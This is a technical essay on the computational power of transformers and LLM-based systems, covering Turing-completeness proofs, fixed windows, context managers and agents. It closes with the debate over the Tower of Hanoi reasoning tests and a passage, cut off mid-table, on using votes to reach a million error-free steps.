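The queue construction shows that the transformer can do whatever the Turing machine can. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the last s(n) tokens on its tape and computing the next one beside them. It then erases its intermediate work, deletes the oldest token and repeats. The transformer's parameters fit in the machine's table because their number is fixed.

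The window therefore has to grow with the space a computation uses rather than its time. To simulate the ten-rule machine checking four million symbols, the earlier constructions would need a window of about 8 trillion tokens, one for each step, while Li and Wang's needs about 4 million. The gap is probably larger for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program needs only modest space to track the current position, but computer scientists widely conjecture that the number of steps needed to solve a puzzle grows faster than any polynomial in its size.

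The drawback is the number of tokens, which can reach t × s. For the string of four million symbols, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens. At a thousand tokens per second, writing them would take about a billion years.

The construction works for every Turing machine, including a universal one. A single transformer of fixed size can therefore compute any computable function if its prompt (the text the user supplies) describes the right machine and its window is long enough. Li and Wang add that the prompt need not describe a method, because the transformer could simulate Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs and checks their answers. Levin's search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, but that factor can be astronomical because a 100-bit program gets about one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the running time. Universal search shows that a fixed set of parameters does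 not in principle prevent general problem-solving, but it is useless as a model of how anyone solves problems.

The position code is the only part of the model that changes with the length of the window, because it must be 2 at exactly the distance of the oldest token. Li and Wang don't count the code as a parameter, because training does not set it. That convention is reasonable, but somebody still has to know how much space a computation will need before it starts, and the theorem covers a series of window lengths, not one fixed model. For a universal machine, no method can predict the space in general. In their conference slides, Li and Wang list the dependence on an assumed space limit as a weakness.

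Li, Mao and Teng (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding*, removed the need for a prediction. Their window starts at about the length of the input, and each new token includes a bit that determines whether the oldest token drops out or stays. If it stays, the window grows by one token, so the window, like a Turing machine's tape, gets longer only when the computation needs more room.

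The transformer also has no position code, so it cannot look up the oldest token. Instead, it works out which symbol has just left the window. Suppose the queue was B C D A, and the state records that each of these symbols occurred an odd number of times. If the window now has an odd number of C's, D's and A's but an even number of B's, then a B has dropped out. Recording odd or even for each symbol takes a fixed amount of memory. To find out whether a symbol's count is odd or even, the transformer averages over the window and compares the symbol's share with that of a marker token that appears once. If A's make up 0.4 of the window and the marker 0.2, there are two A's. The number of bits needed to tell such fractions apart grows with the logarithm of the window's length.

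### Fewer tokens

In their later paper, Li and Wang use several queues to reduce the number of tokens. They store each tape as two stacks, as Siegelmann and Sontag did, and spread each stack over queues of increasing size, with the top of the stack in the smallest. With a tape of a million squares and three queue sizes, the queues have around 100, 10,000 and a million places. Adding or removing a symbol usually means cycling through only the smallest queue. The machine uses larger queues less often, as with the blocks in Hennie and Stearns's universal machine, so each size adds at most a few hundred tokens per step on average, whereas a single queue could need a million.

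In general, the work per step falls from s to s^c, and c can be as small as one likes if the model has enough attention heads. Each queue needs its own head, which looks back a fixed distance, so one tape with three sizes needs 18 heads. Large models have thousands of heads across all their layers, and with that many, looking back 1, 2, 4, 8 tokens and so on would be enough. The position code still assumes that the space is known in advance, and it is an open question whether the work per step can fall to a constant.

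A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers L times before it produces a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) uses the loop to carry out L steps of Li and Wang's queue machine for each token. This shrinks the window and the number of tokens by a factor of L, but not the memory. Transformers store intermediate results for each token in the window, and here they store a separate set for every pass through the loop. With a million squares and L = 100, the window has about 10,000 tokens with 100 sets of results each. The proof assumes that the input is already in this store and does not count the work of putting it there. The result also implies that the length of a chain of thought need not show how much computation a model has done, since the text in this example contains only every hundredth state.

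### Ordinary attention and low precision

Real transformers use *softmax* instead of hardmax. Softmax gives every token some weight, proportional to e raised to the power of its score. In a window of four tokens with Li and Wang's scores of 2, 0, 0 and 1, the oldest token gets 61% of the weight. In a window of 1,000 it gets 0.7%, and the other tokens together far outweigh the symbol it holds. Multiplying all the scores by a large number concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring token, but longer windows need larger multipliers.

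*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention, using a transformer that counts tokens instead of singling one out. The transformer simulates a counter machine, a finite automaton that can add to and subtract from a few numbers and test whether they are zero. To check whether a text has an even number of a's, for instance, a counter machine can start with the number of a's and keep subtracting 2. Each token the transformer writes stands for one subtraction, so the counter's value is the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens. With six a's, the transformer writes three tokens, reaches 0 and accepts. With five, it writes three tokens, reaches −1 and rejects because it has no rule for that value.

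Counting ignores the order of the letters, so a transformer of this kind cannot recognise palindromes, words that read the same backwards. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a position code, and the same code works for every Turing machine. The transformer first writes filler tokens until the length of the text, in binary, marks the positions where a given letter occurs. This takes over two million tokens even for an input of 20 letters, so the result settles a question of principle but the method is impractical.

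Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoided this cost by letting the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow slowly, with the logarithm of the space the computation uses. The vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, and extra layers round any value that is off by up to a quarter back to the nearest of the three, much as a laptop's memory chip refreshes its cells. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

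The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the new state, the symbol written and the move. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves to get the head's position, then looks for the latest token that records a write to that square. This record grows with every step, so the model occasionally writes a summary of the tape's contents, the state and the head's position, and continues from the summary alone, as Turing's clerk did from his notes. For a tape of 100 squares, a summary every hundred steps or so roughly doubles the number of tokens, but the window never has to hold more than a few hundred.

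The table compares the constructions, leaving out constant factors. Here t is the number of steps, s is the space, and c is a number that can be made small.

| Construction | Window | Tokens written | What else grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | input + t | t | precision, with log t |
| Li and Wang, one queue | s | t × s | nothing, but the position code changes |
| Li and Wang, several queues | s | t × s^c | nothing, but the position code changes |
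| Li and colleagues | s | t × s | precision, with log s |
| Jiang and colleagues | exponential in t | exponential in t | precision, with t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | s | t | layers and vectors, with log s |
| Zhou and Lu | s / L | t × s^c / L | stored results per token, with L |

### What training finds

These theorems prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it would by training transformers from scratch on five arithmetical tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. The training inputs had at most 100 symbols. When the numbers were in binary, models with the position code were right every time on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols. Models without the code scored 64% to 95% on short inputs and 0% on these longer ones. When the numbers were rows of identical letters, where order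 carries no information, models without a code scored at least 99.7%. These results agree with the theory.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search program that solves Sudoku puzzles by trying digits and backtracking. A six-layer model learned the task well if it wrote a summary after every 512 tokens. Without summaries, a model of the same size did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. The result favours their theory, which suggests using larger models, over the earlier proofs, which suggest using higher precision, at least for this task.

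A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took one to nine million tokens each. The search program needs no more space for a hard Sudoku than for an easy one, so the model could use windows of the same length for a thousand times as many steps. However, the model had learned to carry out a method it was given and did not have to find one.

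## A language model with a fixed window and an outside memory

Most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete let the window grow with the input or the computation. A language model in everyday use has a fixed window, perhaps a million tokens long, and fixed precision. Whether the proofs apply to it depends on whether the window counts as part of the machine or as its tape.

### One machine or a family

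Akhlaghpour, who proposed the RNA computer, examined sixteen papers on the subject in the blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023). In the October 2024 revision, Akhlaghpour concluded that five of them wrongly claim Turing-completeness, eight change the transformer so much that the result only resembles one, and three make no such claim but are easily misread as making it. These groups overlap. Li and Wang's construction and the first proof for softmax attention came later.

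The original post gave a shorter argument that a finite automaton can simulate a transformer because a transformer has a maximum window. Akhlaghpour withdrew this as a mistake. Attention applies the same parameters to every token, whether there are ten or ten million, so the parameters set no limit on the length of the text. A model may work badly on very long texts, but it can in principle read them and store information in the text as it grows. Akhlaghpour also accepts higher precision for harder inputs, as long as it stays finite, just as one can move a program to a computer with more memory.

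Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, credit this post as their inspiration but draw the machine's boundary differently, counting the window and the precision as part of it. They list fourteen constructions, including nearly all those in the previous section's table. All fourteen let the window grow, and twelve also let the precision grow. In their view, such a proof describes a family of models, one for each length, and does not show what a single model can do on all lengths.

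A circuit of logic gates has a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit for strings of four symbols cannot take six. In 1972 John Savage proved that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then for each n there is a circuit that solves it for inputs of length n, with a number of gates at most proportional to T(n)². The ten-rule machine therefore has a matching circuit for each input length, but no single circuit handles every length as the machine's table of rules does.

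A family of circuits can solve problems that no Turing machine can. Suppose we number all Turing machines, and the circuit for inputs of length n must output whether machine n halts on a blank tape. The answer depends only on n, so a circuit that always outputs that answer is correct. Some family of these circuits therefore solves the halting problem for blank tapes, although no algorithm can produce the right circuit for every n.

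This extreme case doesn't apply to Li and Wang's family of models, because only the window's length and the position code change from one model to the next. Like Casares's finite machines, the models share a processor and differ in the length of their tapes. But somebody still has to replace one model with the next when the space runs out, so the objection is right about what Li and Wang proved.

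### Model, decoding rule and context manager

Cui and colleagues describe a language model in use as a fixed system of three parts, written (T, D, C):

- T is a transformer with fixed parameters, fixed precision and a window of N tokens. It gives a probability to each token that could come next.
- D is the *decoding rule*, which chooses one token, for instance the most probable.
- C is the *context manager*. It stores the text, selects at most N tokens for the model to read, and updates the stored text when the model has written a new token.

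The three parts repeat this cycle until the model writes a token that ends the computation. Together, T and D amount to a finite table with one entry for each possible content of the window. With a vocabulary of 262 tokens and a window of two, the table has 262² = 68,644 entries. Any memory that grows must therefore be in the text that C stores, and the same kind of model can be part of a very weak system or a very strong one:

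| What the context manager does | What can grow | Power of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | nothing | a finite automaton at most |
| Keeps a queue and adds one token per step | nothing (the queue stays as long as the input) | a Turing machine with space proportional to the input |
| Keeps a queue and adds up to two tokens per step | the queue | a Turing machine |
| Reads and writes an outside memory | the outside memory | a Turing machine |

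### Replacing old text with a summary

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI have a command that replaces part of a long conversation with a shorter summary. In Cui and colleagues' simplest version, the summary is a single token. If the stored text is too long, the model receives the first N − 1 tokens and an instruction to summarise them, and the manager replaces those tokens with the summary.

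Suppose N is 6, the vocabulary includes numerals up to 99, and the task is to check that a string has as many 0s as 1s after them. The summary can be the number of 0s still unmatched. On eight 0s followed by eight 1s, the system works as follows:

| Text read | Token written | Input left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 5 | 00011111111 |
| 5 0 0 0 1 | 7 | 1111111 |
| 7 1 1 1 1 | 3 | 111 |
| 3 1 1 1 | accept | none |

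(A complete version needs a second set of numerals to record that the 1s have begun, so that it can reject a later 0.)

After each summary, only one token remains of the text the system has read. That token serves as the state of an automaton that has one state per token in the vocabulary, so the pigeonhole proof applies.

Longer summaries don't change this, because a summary that fits in the window can take only a fixed number of values. Cui and colleagues prove it with a Turing machine that simulates the whole system. The machine reads the input once from left to right, keeps at most N tokens on its work tape, and uses a fixed amount of extra space to calculate the model's next token. It uses constant space in total, so it recognises only regular languages. No system of this kind can check, for every length, whether two strings are identical, whether one string is the reverse of another,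 or whether a binary sum is correct.

Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries escape this limit because each one contains the simulated machine's entire tape, so their window grows with the space.

### What "only regular" means for a million tokens

A fixed window does limit a model, but the practical effect depends on the task. A window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can have about 100,000 to the power of 1,000,000 different contents, or 10 to the power of 5 million. Each of these can act as a state of the equivalent automaton. Doubling the window squares the number of possible contents, and Cui and colleagues suggest this growth as another way to look at the gains that come with larger models.

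No finite automaton can match 0s with 1s in strings of every length, but this system could do it for any string that anyone could ever write, because its summary has to hold only a count. Even a count of all the atoms in the observable universe has only 81 digits, so a model with suitable parameters could keep the count in a tiny part of its window.

Comparing two strings is harder, because the memory it takes grows with their length. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a full window holds about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes. The system cannot reliably compare strings longer than that. The laptop's limit was about 8,000 times higher.

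We therefore learn little from the fact that a system can recognize only regular languages until we know how much a task requires it to remember. If that amount grows like the number of digits in a count, no practical input is long enough to reach the limit, but if it grows in proportion to the input, a few megabytes of input are enough. An actual model might fail on much shorter inputs, since it has to write its summary before it reads the rest of the text and may leave out something that matters later.

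### A queue and a window of two tokens

Another kind of manager keeps the whole text in a queue, and the model reads the first N tokens. The manager then adds the new token at the rear and deletes the one at the front. The queue always has the same length as the input, so a Turing machine can simulate the system in space proportional to the input's length.

Conversely, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model with a window of only two tokens can simulate any linear bounded automaton. In Li and Wang's construction, the window covers the whole queue, so the model can read the oldest and newest tokens together. A model that can read only the first two tokens has to find the simulated head by a mark attached to one of the tokens.

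Moving the mark to the left is easy. The model copies the front token to the rear, and adds the mark if the token after it is marked. Here a star shows the mark, which starts on C:

| Step | Tokens read | Token added | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | A B C* D |
| 1 | A B | A | B C* D A |
| 2 | B C* | B* | C* D A B* |
| 3 | C* D | C | D A B* C |

After one trip round the queue, the mark is on B. Moving the mark right is much harder, because when the model copies a token, it can read the token on its right but not the one on its left. The mark therefore has to move left all the way round the ring until it reaches the token to the right of where it started.

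The system also has to recognise when the mark has arrived. It does this with a stationary mark at the starting place, a fast mark, and a slow mark that advances one place each time the fast mark goes round the ring. When the slow mark is just to the right of the starting place, a last signal travels left round the ring to fix it there. With n tokens in the queue, a move to the left takes n − 1 steps, and a move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. For a queue of 1,000 tokens, that is 999 steps to move left and 998,002,001 to move right.

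This system can compare strings and check sums of any length, but its memory cannot grow after the input arrives. A user who wants more working space has to add blank tokens in advance. Schuurmans and colleagues removed this restriction by letting the model write two tokens in some steps. The manager still deletes only one, so the queue gets longer by one token whenever the simulated machine moves onto a fresh square. With that change, a window of two tokens is enough to simulate any Turing machine.

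Cui and colleagues add that an ordinary model, which writes one token at a time, could do this with a window of three tokens. The manager would call the model twice on the same pair of tokens, each time with a control token in front to request the first or second token of the output.

Schuurmans and colleagues also tried the idea on an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated the universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols into 2,027 rules for pairs of tokens, using 262 different tokens. With a single prompt, and always choosing the most probable token, the model applied every rule correctly. Because no other pairs can come up, this check covers computations of any length.

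They concede that the arrangement may seem peculiar, since the model learned to predict the token right after its window, but here that token goes to the far end of the queue. It is also far too slow to use.

### An outside memory

A year earlier, Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had built a universal machine more directly by giving Flan-U-PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, something like a computer's memory. The memory was a dictionary, which stores values under names. It held the position of the head, fifteen prompts (one for each state of the same 15-state machine), and the symbol on each tape square, stored under the square's number.

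In state A, for example, the machine leaves a 0 as it is, moves right and goes into state B. Each such step takes one cycle:

1. A short program fetches the prompt for state A and inserts the scanned symbol, 0.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a line that sets the next prompt to B, sets the present square to 0 and adds 1 to the position.
3. The program carries out these assignments in the dictionary, and the next cycle begins.

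The prompts leave out the number of the square, which the program fills in afterwards, so they stay the same length however far the head travels. The 15 states and 2 symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing on both symbols, which leaves 29 cases to check. The model got all 29 right, and Schuurmans calls this a brute-force proof. Cui and colleagues count it only as experimental evidence, because it doesn't explain how a transformer performs these operations.

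Not all of the models Schuurmans tried succeeded. Flan-U-PaLM's behaviour was "brittle", and it could follow "if … then" instructions but could not reliably follow "if … then … else" instructions. The later test with Gemini involved seventy times as many rules.

Schuurmans allowed only simple text matching between the model and the memory, which a finite automaton can do, so that the program connecting them could not be the source of the system's universality. Cui and colleagues explain that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is, even if the model always writes the same word. They therefore admit only managers that keep a fixed amount of information besides their queues and apply fixed, local operations to those queues.

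Many current AI agents can run programs and save files, so they fall into this trivial case, up to the size of their disks. Their memory can grow, but the model deserves no credit for that. Even in Schuurmans's system, the model does only what a table with thirty cells could do. The system could run any program placed in the dictionary, but someone else has to write the program.

### Unlimited text, fixed precision

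Akhlaghpour's correction left open the possibility that, if the window is not part of the model, a single model could work on texts of every length without a manager. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show that this is impossible if the model's precision is fixed. The transformer they study can read its entire input and everything it has written, however long, and it uses softmax and the *rotary* position code common in current models. This code turns the distance between two tokens into angles and uses their sines and cosines.

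Rounding makes the position code repeat. Suppose the computer keeps one decimal place. A full turn is then 2 × 3.1 = 6.2, and if each token adds an angle of 0.1, the code repeats every 62 tokens. Rounding also limits attention. To calculate the weights, softmax divides a number for each token by the sum of all these numbers. If the largest value the computer can store is 10, the sum overflows when more than 100 tokens contribute at least 0.1 each. The computer then treats the sum as infinite, and every weight becomes 0.

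Suppose a one-layer model is given the sum 1 + 1 + … + 1, once with 10,000 ones and once with 9,938. The 62 extra tokens are identical to many others, and their distances have the same code. Either their weight is 0, or there are so many tokens like them that the sum over tokens overflows in both cases. The model therefore computes the same numbers for both inputs and writes the same next token. The two texts still differ only in those 62 terms, so every later token is also the same, through the chain of thought to the answer. The model gives both sums the same answer, so at least one is wrong.

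The proof extends this to any number of layers and decimal places, so no fixed-precision transformer can correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. As with the million-token window, the length at which it must fail can be very large. With four decimal places, the proof may guarantee an error only for sums with trillions of terms.

Unlimited precision removes the overflow, but each earlier token then has little effect on the model's final scores when the text is long. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes these scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. For two layers, this bound is 500 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. Changing one digit of a long sum changes the answer but hardly changes the scores, so the model cannot keep scoring the right token above the others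 by any fixed margin as the sums get longer. They leave open whether a model with unlimited precision and no required margin can be Turing-complete.

### Why Li and Wang's theorem still holds

Li and Wang also keep the parameters and the precision fixed, and they proved that their transformers are Turing-complete. The two theorems are compatible because the models differ in other ways:

| | Li and Wang | Qiao and colleagues |
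|---|---|---|
| Position code | Changes with the length of the window | Same formula for every length, so it repeats after rounding |
| Attention | Hardmax, which copies one token exactly | Softmax, with a sum that can overflow |
| Old text | Drops out of the window | Stays |
| What they prove | For each amount of space, some model has enough | No single model is enough for every length |

Li and Wang's position code is never ambiguous, but it is made for one window length, and under Qiao and colleagues' standard, a model with a longer window is a different model. The last row is like saying that every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

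Li, Mao and Teng's transformer avoids the theorem in another way, because its precision grows with its window.

### An agent with a memory

Qiao and colleagues then prove that fixed precision is enough if the transformer is part of an *agent*, a system that calls a model repeatedly and stores the results. Their agent has a decision model, an execution model, a memory and a few simple tools, and one transformer can serve as both models. The memory holds the simulated machine's tape, with the state written just before the scanned symbol, as on the tape of Turing's universal machine.

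In each cycle, the decision model checks whether the machine has halted. If not, a tool fetches the state and the symbols on either side of it, the execution model applies the rule, and another tool writes the new piece back. The ten-rule machine's first three steps on 0011 would go like this, with the state in brackets:

| Cycle | Piece fetched | Piece written back | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
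| 1 | blank [q0] 0 | blank X [q1] | X [q1] 0 1 1 |
| 2 | X [q1] 0 | X 0 [q1] | X 0 [q1] 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 [q1] 1 | [q2] 0 Y | X [q2] 0 Y 1 |

The execution model reads only a few tokens, so the length of the tape cannot cause rounding errors. The precision it needs depends on the number of states in the simulated machine, not on the input. A universal machine has a fixed number of states, so one agent could run any program.

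This agent is not quite a fixed system as Cui and colleagues define it, because the decision model reads the whole memory in every cycle, and the memory can outgrow any window. But the model only has to detect whether a certain token is present, which a fixed-precision transformer can do in a text of any length. The tools do more than they might appear to, because they have to find the head in a long memory.

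Qiao and colleagues also compared a single model with an agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 for each of thirteen lengths from 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to give the answer in one response. In the agent, the model chose which operator to apply next, a tool fetched that operator and its two numbers, the model calculated the result, and a tool put it back into the expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the memory went from 3 + 19/3, with the second division still to be done, to 3 plus the fraction 19/3, and then to 28/3.

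GLM4.5-air answered 72.92% of the expressions correctly on its own and 83.38% as an agent. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but its errors from breaking the required format or running out of tokens rose from 11 to 90. On expressions with 30 operators, the agent beat the single model by 35 percentage points with GLM4.5-air, 23 with Llama3.1-8B and 18 with Qwen3-8B. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake and a wrong result stays in the memory.

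The agent could use many more tokens than the single model. A single response could have at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent had up to 512 for every call, and an expression with 30 operators takes about 60 calls. Few of the single model's errors came from cut-off responses, so this limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but a fairer comparison would have given both the same number of tokens.

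An expression with 30 operators is also far too short for position codes to repeat or sums to overflow, so the single models failed for some other reason, such as losing track of intermediate results. The agent did better because it did one small operation at a time.

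## The Tower of Hanoi test of 2025

The constructions in the last two sections show what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters and enough memory. In June 2025, a study by Apple researchers started a public argument about how well trained models follow rules in practice. The researchers gave language models puzzles that need many moves, and the models' accuracy fell to nearly zero as the solutions got longer. Most of the argument was about one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi.

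The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, never putting a disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move all the others to the middle peg, and later move them all again onto the largest. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. With n discs the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 discs, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10 and 1,048,575 for 20.

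The solution is long, but it takes very little memory. One only has to record which peg each disc is on, and for 20 discs that takes 32 bits. The rules are short too. If the number of discs is even, the player moves the smallest disc on every odd-numbered move, always to the next peg (from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 to 1). On every other move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. With four discs, the first eight moves are:

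| Move | Disc moved | Peg 1 | Peg 2 | Peg 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 3 2 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 3 | – | 2 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 1 | 3 2 | – |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 2 1 | – |
| 8 | 4 | – | 3 2 1 | 4 |

Seven more moves put the three smaller discs on top of the largest.

### Apple's study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. These included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the last two also had counterparts that answer without a long chain of thought. Each model gave 25 answers of up to 64,000 tokens for each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. The models could not run programs. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the paper used three puzzles that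 involved swapping rows of checkers, getting people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly always right with 5 discs. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 discs, and with a few more they never succeeded. The first wrong move usually came early, typically around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 discs. Claude got past move 100 with 10 discs but sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12. A machine that follows a table would not fail earlier because there were more discs, since the same rules apply at move 50 however many there are.

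Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. They expected this to take much less computation than finding a solution, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. The same thing happened with the checkers puzzle.

The test is harder than it sounds because the method was *recursive*, meaning that it solves the puzzle for n discs by calling itself twice for n − 1 discs. Anyone who carries it out by hand has to remember which calls are unfinished, whereas the alternating rule above requires only the last move and the present position.

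### The argument over the study

The scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, called the study "pretty devastating". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he took it as support for a claim he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data but tend to break down outside them. He noted that Claude solved fewer than 80% of the 7-disc puzzles and almost none with 8, although any first-year computer science student should be able to write a program that solves them. Mirzadeh told him the researchers had not argued that having limits means models lack intelligence, since people have limits too. For Mirzadeh, the important result was that supplying the method didn't help.

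Marcus conceded that many people also go wrong with 8 discs. He answered that we invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for models with gigabytes of it. This reply confuses being reliable with having a general method. Unreliability is a good reason not to use a language model as a calculator, but it doesn't show that the model has no general method, just as slips in long multiplication don't show that a person doesn't know how to multiply. Miller and Chomsky distinguished competence from performance for such cases. Giving the models the method was a better test, and the result counts against them.

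The most widely read reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. It made three objections:

- **Length of the answer.** A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Some models also stopped early and explained that they did not want the answer to get too long.
- **Impossible puzzles.** The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, but the researchers had counted failures on such puzzles against the models.
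- **Another form of answer.** When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, in under 5,000 tokens.

The second objection was right, and Apple's researchers dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version. They added that the models had already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

The first objection is much weaker. Lawsen first put the limit at 6 or 7 discs, close to where accuracy fell, by assuming that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that they didn't, and Lawsen conceded in the corrected version that accuracy fell well before the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen then suggested that the models had chosen to stop. This can explain an answer that breaks off, but not an illegal move 100 moves into the puzzle. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning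 of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. None of their answers was cut off, so length was not the main problem there either.

As for the third objection, Lawsen admitted that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so a model may have reproduced one. The revised Apple paper compares asking for a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. Writing a program shows that a model can state general rules for the puzzle, but another machine has to carry them out, which was the part the models had got wrong.

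Lawsen did not mean the comment entirely seriously. It credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen saying it was meant as "obvious satire". The joke does not affect the objection about impossible puzzles, which anyone can check.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still struggled at around 8 discs. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at 4 discs, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without finishing. On the river puzzle, the model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves.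 The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Very few sequences of moves solve them, so difficulty does not depend only on the length of the solution.

### Why small errors matter in long runs

Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets s steps right in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself s times:

| Discs | Steps | Chance of no error |
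|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |

A model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of solving the puzzle with 20 discs. A Turing machine follows its table without error, so proofs about what it can do don't have to account for this. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a model of compounding errors to explain which puzzles such systems can learn, and lists growth in solution length among the main factors.

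The sum assumes that errors are independent, and within one long answer they are not. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula behind this table fits the data poorly. In their account, attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, these small errors add up as the text gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two numbers that depend on the model and the prompt: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If q is 2, it simplifies to

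accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares it with independent errors, with both set to give 50% at a length of 200.

| Length of the task | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 71% | 94% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 16% |

Accuracy stays close to perfect for a while and then falls quickly, so a gradual build-up of noise can look like a sudden collapse.

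Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they used 10 discs with shuffled labels, so that a model could not recite a memorized solution, and asked for the first c moves. They also supplied a simpler method than Apple's, in which the position of the rightmost 1 in the move number, written in binary, shows which disc to move. Move 6 is 110, with the rightmost 1 in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed, in the way the formula predicts. The recursion in Apple's method therefore does not fully explain the failures, which Raju and Netrapalli attribute to accumulated noise rather than a collapse of reasoning.

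Their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula fitted once the prompt prescribed a method. They also reduced errors in multiplication by having a model label each digit with its place in the number. With these labels, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without them. The labels do the same job as the marks that Turing's machines write beside symbols to find them again.

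### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 discs by giving each step to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call received the alternating rule, the previous move and the current position, but nothing else about the earlier steps. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and a program put both into the prompt for the next step.

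The puzzle could therefore not go wrong through a growing text, and the error rate per step hardly changed as the number of discs grew. But an error rate of about one in 1,000 would still ruin a run of a million steps, so they added a vote. The program asked the model the same question several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

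1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead needed (k) | Chance that the vote picks a wrong answer | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically none |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
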